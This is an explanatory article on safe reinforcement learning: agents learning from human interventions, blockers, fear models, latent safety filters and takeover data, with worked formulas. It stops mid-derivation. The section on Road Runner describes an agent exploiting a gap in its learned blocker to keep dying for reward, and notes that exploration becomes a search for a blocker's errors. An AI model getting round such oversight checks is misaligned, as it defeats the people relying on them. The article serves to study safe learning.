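# Learning which states are catastrophic from human interventions, labels and demonstrations

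## Why would an agent have to learn about catastrophes from people?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. This works well in games and simulators, where losing a life does no harm. It works badly where one error can kill someone or wreck a machine, because the agent cannot tell which errors are catastrophic until it has made them. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tried to get that knowledge from people. A person may watch the agent and stop it, mark the outcomes that must not recur, or act carefully while a program records what the person never does. A second program can learn from this evidence to recognise catastrophes and the situations that lead to them.

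In this literature, even a small event can count as a catastrophe. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) calls an action catastrophic if the person overseeing the agent finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car may drive slowly while it learns, for example, but it may never hit a pedestrian. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reserves the word for irreparable errors, such as a crash, which good driving afterwards cannot make up for. The two definitions mostly cover the same events, but a chatbot's offensive post can meet only the first, because the company can delete the post and still refuse to tolerate another. The first, wider definition is more practical here because a person can apply it without first working out what is reversible.

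### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Suppose the agent drives a car. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, including the car's speed and position, the road surface and the other traffic. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as brake or steer. After each action, the environment moves to a new state. This *transition* usually involves chance, since the same pressure on the brake stops the car sooner on dry tarmac than on wet leaves. The agent also receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state, and learning means improving the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) compares the process to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who finds the correct angle of the handlebars by wobbling and falling, without being told it.

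Researchers usually write the whole set-up as a *Markov decision process*, a list (S, A, T, R, γ) of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" names an assumption, namely that once the current state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of what comes next. A single camera image breaks it, because two identical images can hide two different speeds. The discount factor sets how much the future counts. The agent tries to maximise the *return*,

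G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

so that with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps further off has about 35 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

Many agents learn by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step, which yields a reward r and a new state s′, the agent moves Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally takes a random one, because an agent that never experiments can keep repeating a poor choice indefinitely. This experimenting is called *exploration*.

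### Why trial and error has to include the error

The update rule changes the estimate Q(s, a) only when the agent experiences that action, or something its neural network treats as similar. Even an enormous penalty for hitting pedestrians cannot prevent the first collision, because the agent receives the penalty only afterwards. Until then, its estimate for "carry on through the crossing" comes from its initial settings. Saunders and colleagues draw this conclusion for *model-free* agents, which learn what actions are worth without building a model of how the world works.

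A cleverer exploration rule does not solve the problem, because an untried action "could lead to paradise or disaster" (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*). Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two irreversible actions. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes them, so no method can guarantee it a good outcome. The only way it can find out by itself which is which is to take the risk.

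Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes away the danger of irreversible mistakes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point to the common assumption of *ergodicity*, under which an agent can get from every state to every other and so can recover from any mistake. Other work resets the agent to a starting point at intervals. A less obvious approach is to judge the agent only against the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, an agent trapped where every action is equally bad is performing perfectly. Optimism, the popular strategy of treating unfamiliar options as promising until they prove otherwise, also assumes the danger away. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observes that it relies on later gains to offset early mistakes.

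Cohen and colleagues dropped the assumption and studied agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally, whatever situation they are in, in any environment a computer could simulate. To have that guarantee, an agent must keep trying everything. They proved that if the environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to cause its destruction, which for a capable machine in the real world would mean having lost most of its powers.

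The theorem does not apply to an agent that doesn't aim to be optimal in every environment. Such an agent can stop exploring early, but its safety then depends on its initial beliefs, which may lead it into a trap as early as the first round. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) conclude in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that in fully general environments an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own and needs some outside guidance.

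Outside guidance could in principle come from something other than a person supervising the agent as it learns. Engineers can list the forbidden actions beforehand, but this is feasible only when there are few of them, and accidents often come in too many forms. Engineers can also let the agent crash in a simulator, but Saunders and colleagues doubted that simulators could reproduce human behaviour well enough for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks involving people. The researchers were more hopeful about *model-based* agents, which learn how the world works and might foresee a disaster without causing it, much as chemists avoid certain substances to which nobody has ever been exposed. Even so, a model of the world only predicts events, such as a car striking a person at 40 km/h, and somebody still has to judge that this must never happen.

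### Three ways for people to supply the judgment

People can supply it before the harm, after it, or without addressing the agent at all. A learner driver meets all three.

In a driving lesson, the instructor has a second brake pedal and can stop the car when the learner fails to brake. Saunders and colleagues gave the same role to an *overseer* placed between the agent and its environment. At each step the overseer sees the state s and the action a that the agent proposes. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action a* to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the usual reward. Each *intervention* prevents harm and provides a labelled example of an action to block in that state. The actions that the overseer lets through become examples of actions to allow. A classifier trained on these examples, called a *blocker*, can later replace the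 overseer.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example, a grid of squares with pits of lava. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the overseer blocks the move, tells the agent that it is still on the same square, and gives it a reward at least as bad as the lava's −200. The agent becomes less likely to try that step again, but never finds out that a person was involved.

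To stop an action, a person must watch all the time and react before the action takes effect. Even then, stopping it works only if the catastrophe is what Saunders and colleagues call *locally avoidable*, meaning that a correction just beforehand would prevent it. An instructor can correct a learner driver who is drifting towards the kerb. But if the learner entered an icy bend too fast, the decisive error came earlier, and braking when the car begins to slide is too late.

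People can also label catastrophes after they happen. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) describes a method of this kind. People specify which states are catastrophes, and a classifier called a *fear model* learns from the run-up to each recorded catastrophe to recognise *danger states*, which are only a few steps away from one. The classifier's output then lowers the agent's reward. Labelling is easier than intervening in time, because recognising a catastrophe takes less skill than foreseeing one. But a catastrophe has to occur before the fear model can learn from it, so the method cannot prevent the first one. It therefore suits simulators, and it suits the paper's aim of stopping agents from making the same mistake over and over.

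The learner has also spent years as a passenger while a parent drove. The parent never explained anything but always slowed down past the school, although keeping up speed would have saved time. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer rules from such restraint. They start from a *nominal reward*, a guess at what the driver wants, leaving aside any prohibitions. Here, it could be reaching the destination quickly. If the driver consistently avoids behavior that would earn more of this reward, the likely explanation is a *constraint*, a rule that certain states or actions must not occur, whatever reward they would bring.

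An agent can infer prohibitions from demonstrations without anyone supervising it or crashing, but the evidence is indirect. In an example from Scobee and Sastry, a general model of cars might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, or 4 m/s², because its engine is too weak. An observer can't tell from the recorded driving that people imposed only the first of these limits. The inference also depends on a guess at the nominal reward. If the parent was enjoying the view rather than hurrying, an observer who assumes hurry will find prohibitions that do not exist.

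### How a learned detector goes wrong

However the examples are collected, a classifier trained on them can make two kinds of error. A *missed catastrophe* is a catastrophic action that it lets through, and a *false alarm* is a harmless action that it stops or penalises. The classifier typically gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks those that score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. A single miss may do irreparable harm, while a false alarm wastes a little time, but too many false alarms will keep the agent from learning its task. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a classifier, because if one action in ten thousand is catastrophic, a classifier that never blocks anything is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

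Training examples also cover only the circumstances in which they were collected. Twenty hours of supervised driving on suburban streets will include no examples of braking on a motorway at night. A change between the situations a model was trained on and those it now meets is called *distribution shift*. It is hard to avoid here, because as the policy improves, the car goes to new places at new speeds. If a forbidden behaviour earns reward, the agent's learning rule will also reinforce any variant the blocker fails to stop, so ordinary exploration becomes a search for the blocker's errors.

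The agent is also subject to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it no longer rehearses. (The name is unrelated to the catastrophes discussed here.) An agent that stored its estimates in a table would keep every entry, but a network uses the same weights for all states, so training on one kind of situation changes its outputs for others. Once the agent has learned to avoid crashes, they disappear from the recent experience on which it trains. The estimates that deterred it then drift, and it may crash again. Lipton and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that must hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that this is undesirable. This problem is a reason to use a separate detector, with its own store of examples, to judge which states are catastrophic.

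A detector could be built to recognise any of three sets of states. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of someone driving through a forest. The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened, here those where the car has hit a tree. A car five metres from a trunk at 100 km/h hasn't hit anything yet, but no steering or braking can prevent the crash. Control engineers call the failure set and states like this one, taken together, the backward reachable tube. Its size depends on the brakes, the tyres and the weather, whereas the failure set depends only on where the trees are. In Lipton's danger states, a crash is near but the driver may still have time to brake, and a warning is useful only while there is time.

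### Facts, values and the unjudged states

The forest example shows the difference between two kinds of knowledge that a detector combines. One kind is about the world, such as how far a car travels before it stops, and an agent can measure this without asking anyone. The other is about what people care about, such as the fact that hitting a child is unacceptable however much time it saves, while hitting a cardboard box is a nuisance. An entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, calls a category *value laden* if an agent could not reliably apply it without knowing a lot about human goals and desires. Its example is an AI that must cure cancer without "important side effects", where which effects count depends on what one considers important.

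The *value content* of a learned detector is what it has learned about which outcomes people mind and how much, as distinct from what it has learned about how the world works. When a driving instructor brakes, the action reflects both an estimate of stopping distance and a judgment about how bad it would be to hit what lies ahead, but the record contains only the braking.

That leaves two questions about every method of this kind: how much the detector learns of what people value, and what it does in states that nobody judged. Learning a little might be welcome, since a device that reliably prevents a few disasters would be useful long before anyone could write down human values in full. But it might be too little to tell a disaster from a nuisance when the two look alike. As for unjudged states, the instructor never braked at a flooded ford because the lessons never went near one, yet the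 classifier will still produce a score for it. The answers to the two questions are connected, because a learner who understands why the instructor braked has some basis for deciding about the ford, which memorising where it happened would not provide.

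## How does a program learn to block what a human overseer blocked?

The best-known early test of learning from interventions dates from 2017, when Saunders and colleagues put a person between a learning agent and three Atari games. They called the scheme human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). They wanted the agent to learn each game without a catastrophe and to need the person for only an afternoon. The scheme succeeded in two games and failed in the third, and the researchers calculated that it would take far too much human time in more complex settings. Much of the later work aims to fix that failure or reduce the human time needed.

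### The scheme, step by step

An untrained agent played the game, which was slowed down so that a person could keep up. Two of the paper's authors acted as overseers and watched every frame for about four and a half hours. They replaced and penalised catastrophic actions, and the program stored a yes-or-no label for every state and action.

The game then stops while the researchers train the blocker. Theirs was a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that finds patterns in images by passing small filters over them. It received the screen image and the proposed action, and it returned a number p between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

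L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

averaged over the stored examples, where y is 1 if the overseer blocked the action and 0 otherwise. This loss counts a missed catastrophe and a false alarm as equally bad. The researchers corrected for that afterwards, by setting the threshold for p as low as the agent's learning allowed.

Once the blocker does well on labelled examples kept out of its training, it replaces the human overseer. The game returns to full speed and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours. The blocker stays in place permanently, so even an agent that acts at random or forgets what it has learned can do no harm, as long as the blocker makes no mistakes.

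A blocker also needs a replacement for each action it blocks. In principle it could learn how the overseer chose replacements, but Saunders and colleagues used simpler methods. In Pong the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders it was the agent's own move without the shot. In Road Runner the agent was penalized for each blocked action and had to choose again until the blocker accepted one. The program never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so that the agent always had a move, but this meant a fatal action would go through if every available action were fatal.

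How much must the overseer know for blocking to work? Abel and colleagues, two of whom went on to work on HIRL, had already given an answer for an idealised case. Suppose the overseer has an estimate of the value of every action in every state, and no estimate is wrong by more than β. The overseer blocks each action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. The best action always survives this rule, because its own estimate is at most β too low and any rival's is at most β too high. A surviving action can be at most 4β worse than the best one:

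true value ≥ estimate − β ≥ (highest estimate − 2β) − β ≥ (best true value − β) − 3β.

If a crash loses 200 points and the overseer's estimates are accurate to within 10, the rule blocks every crash and allows clumsy actions that lose up to 40. Rough estimates are therefore enough when catastrophes are much worse than any other outcome. Saunders made a similar point in an interview, *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), saying that it is often easier to check that an action is safe than to specify the best one.

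The guarantee covers the overseer's own decisions, not a classifier's imitation of them. Abel and colleagues proposed the classifier for cases with too many states to list, but they did not try it with people. In their blocking experiment, a short program replaced the human overseer and stopped a paddle from exceeding a speed limit.

### Catastrophes that a last-second correction can prevent

An Atari agent does no real harm by losing lives, so Saunders and colleagues had to choose which outcomes to count as catastrophic. They chose moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the barriers that protect the agent in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

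These catastrophes are all locally avoidable, which means that an overseer only needs to see that one is imminent and know one action that averts it. A paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up, and a player about to shoot can hold fire. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. The researchers left such cases out because preventing them takes much more skill. In Pong, the overseer would have to play the game well.

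The restriction also makes the blocker's task easier, because the current image usually contains everything needed to recognise a danger one step away. If the danger is far off, the label depends on the overseer's foresight, which the classifier has to learn from the labels. Driving involves both immediate and distant dangers, and the researchers expected the scheme to be more useful for the immediate ones.

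### Pong and Space Invaders

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, either while the person watched or afterwards, and they still played well. The researchers saw no sign that blocking slowed learning, even though it changes what the agent's actions do. Near the bottom of the Pong screen, for example, the "down" command moves the paddle up.

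The researchers also tested whether the Pong blocker worked only for the agent it was trained with. They used it on agents with other network designs, an agent with a different learning algorithm, and one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and the agents still mastered the game. A research team can therefore label once and then try many agents with the same blocker.

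The Pong catastrophe is very simple, however. Whether an action is forbidden depends on how low the paddle is and which way it is about to move. A network with two convolutional layers of four filters each could learn this rule from 120 examples. There is no unusual way for an agent to enter the forbidden zone, so the test provides little evidence about catastrophes that take many forms.

### Why not simply punish the agent?

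Saunders and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which penalizes catastrophes without blocking them. The agents trained under the overseer at first, then continued with nobody to stop them, and the only deterrent was a large negative reward for each catastrophe. In Pong the penalty was 46 points larger than the best total the agents ever achieved, and in Road Runner it was 15,000 points larger, so no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile. Such a penalty was impossible in Space Invaders because the agent's algorithm cut all rewards to plus or minus one. The penalized agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

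There were two possible explanations. The agent chose its actions partly at random, so it might have been picking a bad one now and then. Or continued training might have been overwriting what it had learned, the catastrophic forgetting described earlier. To test these explanations, the researchers counted how often an agent playing Pong with a blocker in place tried to enter the zone. They switched off the randomness, then the learning, then both.

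| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| On | Partly random | 0.012 |
| On | Always the most probable | 0.079 |
| Off | Partly random | 0.003 |
| Off | Always the most probable | 0 |

Removing only the randomness made matters worse. Switching off only the learning cut the attempts to a quarter, and switching off both stopped them. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability that its network gave to the forbidden action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent's tendency to avoid the zone faded without new experience to reinforce it, so the agent had no lasting knowledge that the zone was bad. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues also tackles this problem, but it changes the reward instead of the action.

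### How the Road Runner agent got past its blocker

Unlike Pong, Road Runner has a scoring system that rewards the catastrophe. An agent that dies at the right moment on the first level has to repeat part of it, and it collects more points there than on the harder second level. Agents without oversight often learn to keep dying on purpose. A human player would be unlikely to get stuck this way, since playing the second level eventually earns more points.

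The first blocker seemed to work early in training, when deaths were rare apart from a few short spikes. Scores were low during those spikes, so the agent gained nothing from the deaths the blocker missed. After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight, and the score rose too. Videos showed the agent running along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The blocker still prevented the usual way of dying for points, but it did not recognise this one, presumably because a bird at the top edge looks unlike the other examples. In preliminary runs, agents had found different gaps in an even earlier blocker.

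The agent at some point died in the corner by chance, and the higher score reinforced the behaviour, so this required no plan to deceive the blocker. The Pong zone gave no reward, so a gap in the blocker there would not have attracted an ordinary agent.

The researchers spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 with no oversight. They added no new frames, so at least some of the earlier deaths were due to the overseer's wrong labels rather than to situations missing from the training data. People make mistakes when they judge thousands of frames in a row, and a network trained to imitate them learns those mistakes too.

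The repaired blocker still failed by the scheme's own standard. At 0.0001 deaths per frame, an agent that trains for ten million frames dies about a thousand times. The researchers also found the fault only after the agent had died repeatedly, by watching recordings of it. That is harmless in a game but would be unacceptable with a car. How a blocker handles a new environment, rather than just new behavior from the agent, is discussed later.

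### What the labels cost

The overseer's time is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues wrote the total time C as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must sit through for each catastrophic one. In Pong the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough. This gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, close to the four hours that the Pong labelling took.

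The ratio ρ was that low only because the agent was a beginner and kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of nonstop work. Even at about 0.1 seconds per observation, which the researchers give as the limit of human speed, it would have taken two weeks.

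A more skilled agent attempts fewer catastrophic actions, so a person must watch it for longer to collect examples of them. This is a problem for the systems that most need a reliable blocker, such as cars on public roads, because engineers would never release them before they perform well.

Human oversight also takes longer when dangers are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, an agent can fall to its death from ledges in rooms that it may need 100 million frames to reach. The researchers estimated that overseeing it for that long would take a person at least a year. Interventions can also keep the agent away from situations that need labels. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left, and after a few penalties for shooting the left barrier it stayed beside the wall and never went near the other two. Labelling all three barriers would have taken an estimated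 70 hours. The researchers solved this by starting some rounds with the agent in the middle or on the right, though changing the starting position is often impossible outside a game.

The formula also shows where human time could be saved. A network that learns from fewer examples, or from an overseer who explains what was wrong with an action, reduces N. An agent that seeks out catastrophes in a simulator reduces ρ. The overseer could also skip most of the safe observations by watching only when the agent nears danger or unfamiliar territory, but this requires a system that never fails to call them back when needed. In the 2020 interview, Saunders thought a complete handover to the blocker might not be possible in many fields, because some situations arise only late in training.

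### Looking ahead before acting

The 2017 paper also suggested using agents that learn a model of the world, and two groups soon combined such models with a blocker. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues began training with a planner in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019). A network learned to predict the next state and reward. The planner tried random sequences of moves in this model, then took the first move of the best one. The overseer blocked unsafe moves for up to 1,000 steps, after which a blocker trained on those decisions took over.

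The planner's steps made better training data than an ordinary agent's. In a small grid world where the agent must not step into water, a blocker trained on 2,000 labelled steps from the planner agreed with the overseer on every test example, compared with 86 per cent for a blocker trained on the ordinary agent's steps. The researchers then tested both agents with weaker blockers trained on 1,000 steps. The planner-based agent stepped into the water 22 times during training, and the ordinary agent 157 times. Without any blocker the figures were 100 and 188, so the blockers widened the gap between the agents from 88 catastrophes to 135.

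The blocker that failed to prevent those 22 catastrophes had caught every dangerous move in its test set. In HIRL, the human overseer stops supervising once the blocker scores perfectly on held-out examples, but here the blocker did not stay perfect for the rest of training.

This blocker still judged one step at a time. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended blocking to catastrophes that are not locally avoidable. Before each action, its program simulates the agent's current policy for a number of steps in several learned models of the world. Several blockers score each simulated step, and the program averages their scores for each step and takes the highest average along the path. If that highest average exceeds a threshold, a planner chooses the action instead, steering away from the danger while the catastrophe is still some distance off.

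Two versions of one of Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks show what the look-ahead adds. A puck with a top speed of 0.025 units per step must reach a target without touching a barrier. In the first version, its speed can change by 0.025 per step, so it can stop immediately. In the second, its speed can change by only 0.002 per step, so stopping from full speed takes 13 steps. A version of HIRL with the same blockers and planner, but no look-ahead, worked with the first puck and failed with the second. It also failed in three other tasks with a robot arm and a four-legged walker. Xu and colleagues' method had almost no catastrophes with either puck. Their method also differed from HIRL in its penalties and in how it explored, so the look-ahead may not explain all of the improvement, but it is the only one of the three changes that could detect a collision 13 steps away.

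The overseers labelled only contact with the obstacle, an easy judgment that took about 0.1 seconds, and the model learned how early to brake. Labelling took three to five hours per task. To keep it that short, the researchers sometimes started the agent next to the obstacle, and they hid the game's own penalty so that the agent would not learn to stay away. Someone also has to choose how far ahead the program looks, and a look-ahead shorter than the stopping distance is of little use. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that this choice requires some prior understanding of the task.

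### Filters that overrule the operator

By 2025 robotics researchers were using the same division of labour in systems that work from camera images. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a "latent safety filter" for a robot arm. A world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts how z will change after an action. People mark the recorded images that show a failure, such as spilled sweets. A small classifier ℓ is trained on these marks to output zero or less when z is a failure.

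The filter then computes how close the robot will come to failure if it does its best from now on. In its simplest form this value V obeys

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where z′ is the next latent state and the maximum is over the available actions. The equation makes a state only as safe as the worst moment on the best path out of it. When V falls close to zero, a backup policy takes over. In one demonstration a person controlled the arm remotely and began to lift an open bag of sweets by its closed end. The filter overrode the person and did not let the arm pull the bag up sharply. In 2017 the person had corrected the program, and here a program trained on people's labels corrected a person.

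A fixed set of labels covers only the failures someone anticipated. *AnySafe* (2025) instead lets the user supply an image of what counts as failure while the robot is running, so the value function has to work for whatever failure the image shows.

These filters rely on a world model's predictions of the future, which are least reliable where training data are scarce. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on data that never showed the robot entering the failure set. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), a model can predict a harmless outcome for an unsafe action and so delay the intervention when it is most needed. The paper proposes measuring the error in recent predictions and assuming the worst case within that margin.

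*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if the latent state does not distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one, a filter strict enough to block the dangerous one will also block the safe one. Adjusting the filter's threshold trades misses against false alarms, but it cannot recover information lost when observations were compressed into the latent state.

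### When people take over for other reasons

Other recent methods use takeovers, in which a person takes control of a robot or car for a while. This provides plenty of data, since operators intervene anyway. But a takeover doesn't always indicate a catastrophe, as a block by an Atari overseer did, because an operator may take over when a robot is stuck, slow or going the wrong way.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, stayed close to the original meaning. Their operator watched a robot hand with 16 joints and pressed a foot pedal only when the robot was about to leave its workspace or had dropped or lost its grip on an object. A network learned to predict the probability p that the operator would take over at the next step. Training then steered the hand towards actions with a high value of

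J = r − d − 0.4p − u,

where r is the predicted reward, d the predicted chance that the attempt ends, and u the disagreement among several models about what happens next. Nothing blocks an action here. The predicted takeover acts as a warning during learning, and it usually comes earlier than the failure itself.

On a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8 per cent of steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3 per cent in the same system without the predictive model. With the pedal switched off, the hand succeeded in 85 to 100 per cent of attempts across five tasks, compared with 60 to 83 per cent without the model. These results come from one operator and one training run per task. Yin and colleagues kept p out of the reward, unlike the penalty in HIRL, because it predicts a person's behaviour and not how bad an outcome is. Including it would let an operator's habits and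 lapses of attention affect all of the agent's value estimates. They expect that a noticeably bolder or more timid operator might require recalibration.

In much of robot learning, though, people step in mainly when an attempt is safe but making no progress, as Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene*. Their module estimates how near the robot is to finishing and takes over when this estimate has stagnated or fallen for several steps. It then guides the robot towards a promising state stored from earlier interventions. On a real robot arm, human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent of steps, while the average success rate rose from 81 to 88 per cent. A successor by Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), *UniIntervene++*, keeps learning when to step in as the robot improves, and brought the human share down to 0.77 per cent. These large reductions come from automating help. In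 the newer system, a person still stands by as the safety override, and the program does not learn that role.

The robot can also reduce the operator's work by requesting help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports that training with a learned rule for these requests worked nearly as well as training under constant supervision, though the expert was a trained program rather than a person.

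A takeover is also more reliable evidence that something was wrong than of what the robot should have done instead. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience controlling robots remotely were asked to supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. Measured against a well-trained reference, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. Poor corrections affect a blocker less than a program that copies them, because a blocker needs only the information that something was wrong.

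Driving provides many records of humans taking over from a program. *TakeAD* (2025) fine-tuned a driving program on expert takeovers, first by imitation and then by preference training that favoured the expert's behaviour over the program's own. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used 11,162 takeovers from supervised cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. They found that drivers often react late, so a program that copies them learns to react late too, and that drivers sometimes take over when the car is doing nothing wrong.

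To fix this, they generated alternatives for the six seconds before each takeover. Some were the driver's correction moved up to two and a half seconds earlier, and others were variations on the car's original plans. A second network, trained on normal driving and on driving that was followed by a takeover, scored them all. In about a third of cases, an alternative scored clearly higher than what had really happened and replaced it as the example to imitate. In 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from real drives, the original program succeeded in 70.9 per cent, a program that imitated the raw records in 75.3 per cent, and one trained on the revised examples in 81.6 per cent.

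That is a real gain in driving skill, but it is still far from HIRL's goal of zero catastrophes. The records also don't separate catastrophes from other reasons for a takeover. Navigation accounted for 35.8 per cent of the takeovers, lane changes for 33.5 per cent and obstacle avoidance for 22.3 per cent. A yes-or-no label for "the driver took over" is the same for a missed turning and a street cleaner stepping into the car's path, so a blocker trained on these labels alone would not learn that the second is worse.

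## How does an agent learn to fear what comes before a catastrophe?

Lipton and colleagues train their fear model on crashes, which are less ambiguous evidence than takeovers. Their method, *intrinsic fear*, lowers the agent's reward for entering the danger states that this model has learned to recognise.

The method relies on most physical disasters taking time to develop. A parked car cannot be underwater a second later, so only a limited set of states is close to any catastrophe. A danger state is one from which a catastrophe is fewer than k steps away, where k is called the *fear radius*. Lipton and colleagues also assume that a good policy rarely or never needs to enter a danger state.

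### From one fall to a penalty

Their simplest test is Adventure Seeker, a game they invented. A player stands on a hill at position s, between 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. Each move takes the player about 0.01 up or down, with some random noise. The reward for each step equals s, so standing higher earns more, but a player who goes past either end falls and dies.

Suppose there is no noise, and an untrained player starts at 0.60 and always moves up. The player reaches 1.00 after 40 moves and falls on the 41st. With a fear radius of 5, the program stores the last five positions before the fall, 0.96 to 1.00, in a *danger buffer*. The 36 earlier positions, 0.60 to 0.95, go into a *safe buffer*.

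After every move, the fear model F trains on a batch of stored positions. Half of the batch comes from the danger buffer, labelled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labelled 0, however long ago the last fall was. F therefore keeps training on dangers that the agent's own network would forget.

The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), which keeps its estimates Q(s, a) in a neural network. Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from the usual target for each estimate, which becomes

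y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where λ, the *fear factor*, sets the size of the penalty. (The paper prints this formula without γ, though its ordinary target includes it.) If the move ends in a catastrophe, the target is simply r − λ.

Now suppose that in a later episode the player stands at 0.95. Let γ be 0.99 and λ be 40, the value used in the experiment. Assume that the agent expects a future return of 90 from either neighbouring position, and that F gives 0.8 for 0.96 and 0.05 for 0.94. The two targets are

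up: 0.95 + 0.99 × 90 − 40 × 0.8 = 58.05
down: 0.95 + 0.99 × 90 − 40 × 0.05 = 88.05,

so the agent learns to step back. A step over the edge from 1.00 would have a target of 1 − 40 = −39. That last figure is an ordinary penalty for the catastrophe, and the Atari agents of Saunders and colleagues never quite stopped causing catastrophes under such a penalty. The deduction of 32 for moving to 0.96 is the new element. An agent whose estimates have drifted, and who wanders back towards the edge, loses reward several steps before the fall and can correct itself without falling again.

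F is meant to estimate the probability of an imminent catastrophe, but drawing each training batch equally from the two buffers inflates its estimates. Suppose that one stored state in a thousand is a danger state, and that a catastrophe follows a particular position in 1 per cent of visits. Balancing the batches multiplies the odds for that position by 999, from 1 in 99 to about 10 to 1, so a perfectly trained F would output about 0.91 even though the actual risk is 1 per cent. The error is on the side of caution, but it grows as the agent improves and catastrophes become rarer.

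### How much reward the fear can cost

An agent that pursues a changed reward might end up with a worse policy. Lipton and colleagues' first theorem limits the damage. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let η(π) be the average reward per step under policy π, with later steps discounted if γ is below 1. Let π* be the best policy without the fear penalty, and suppose that it spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. If π̃ is the best policy with the penalty, then

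η(π*) ≥ η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε.

Under the fear penalty, π* loses at most λ on a fraction ε of its steps, so its penalised average reward is at least η(π*) − λε. The policy π̃ has the highest penalised average of any policy, so its penalised average is at least as high. Removing the penalties cannot lower that average, which proves the right-hand inequality. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.005 per step on average, on a scale where the highest possible reward is 1.

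The same argument also limits how often the new policy enters danger. Suppose that F is exact, equal to 1 in danger states and 0 elsewhere, and that π̃ spends a fraction ε̃ of its time in danger. Its penalised average is then η(π̃) − λε̃, and

η(π̃) − λε̃ ≥ η(π*) − λε ≥ η(π̃) − λε.

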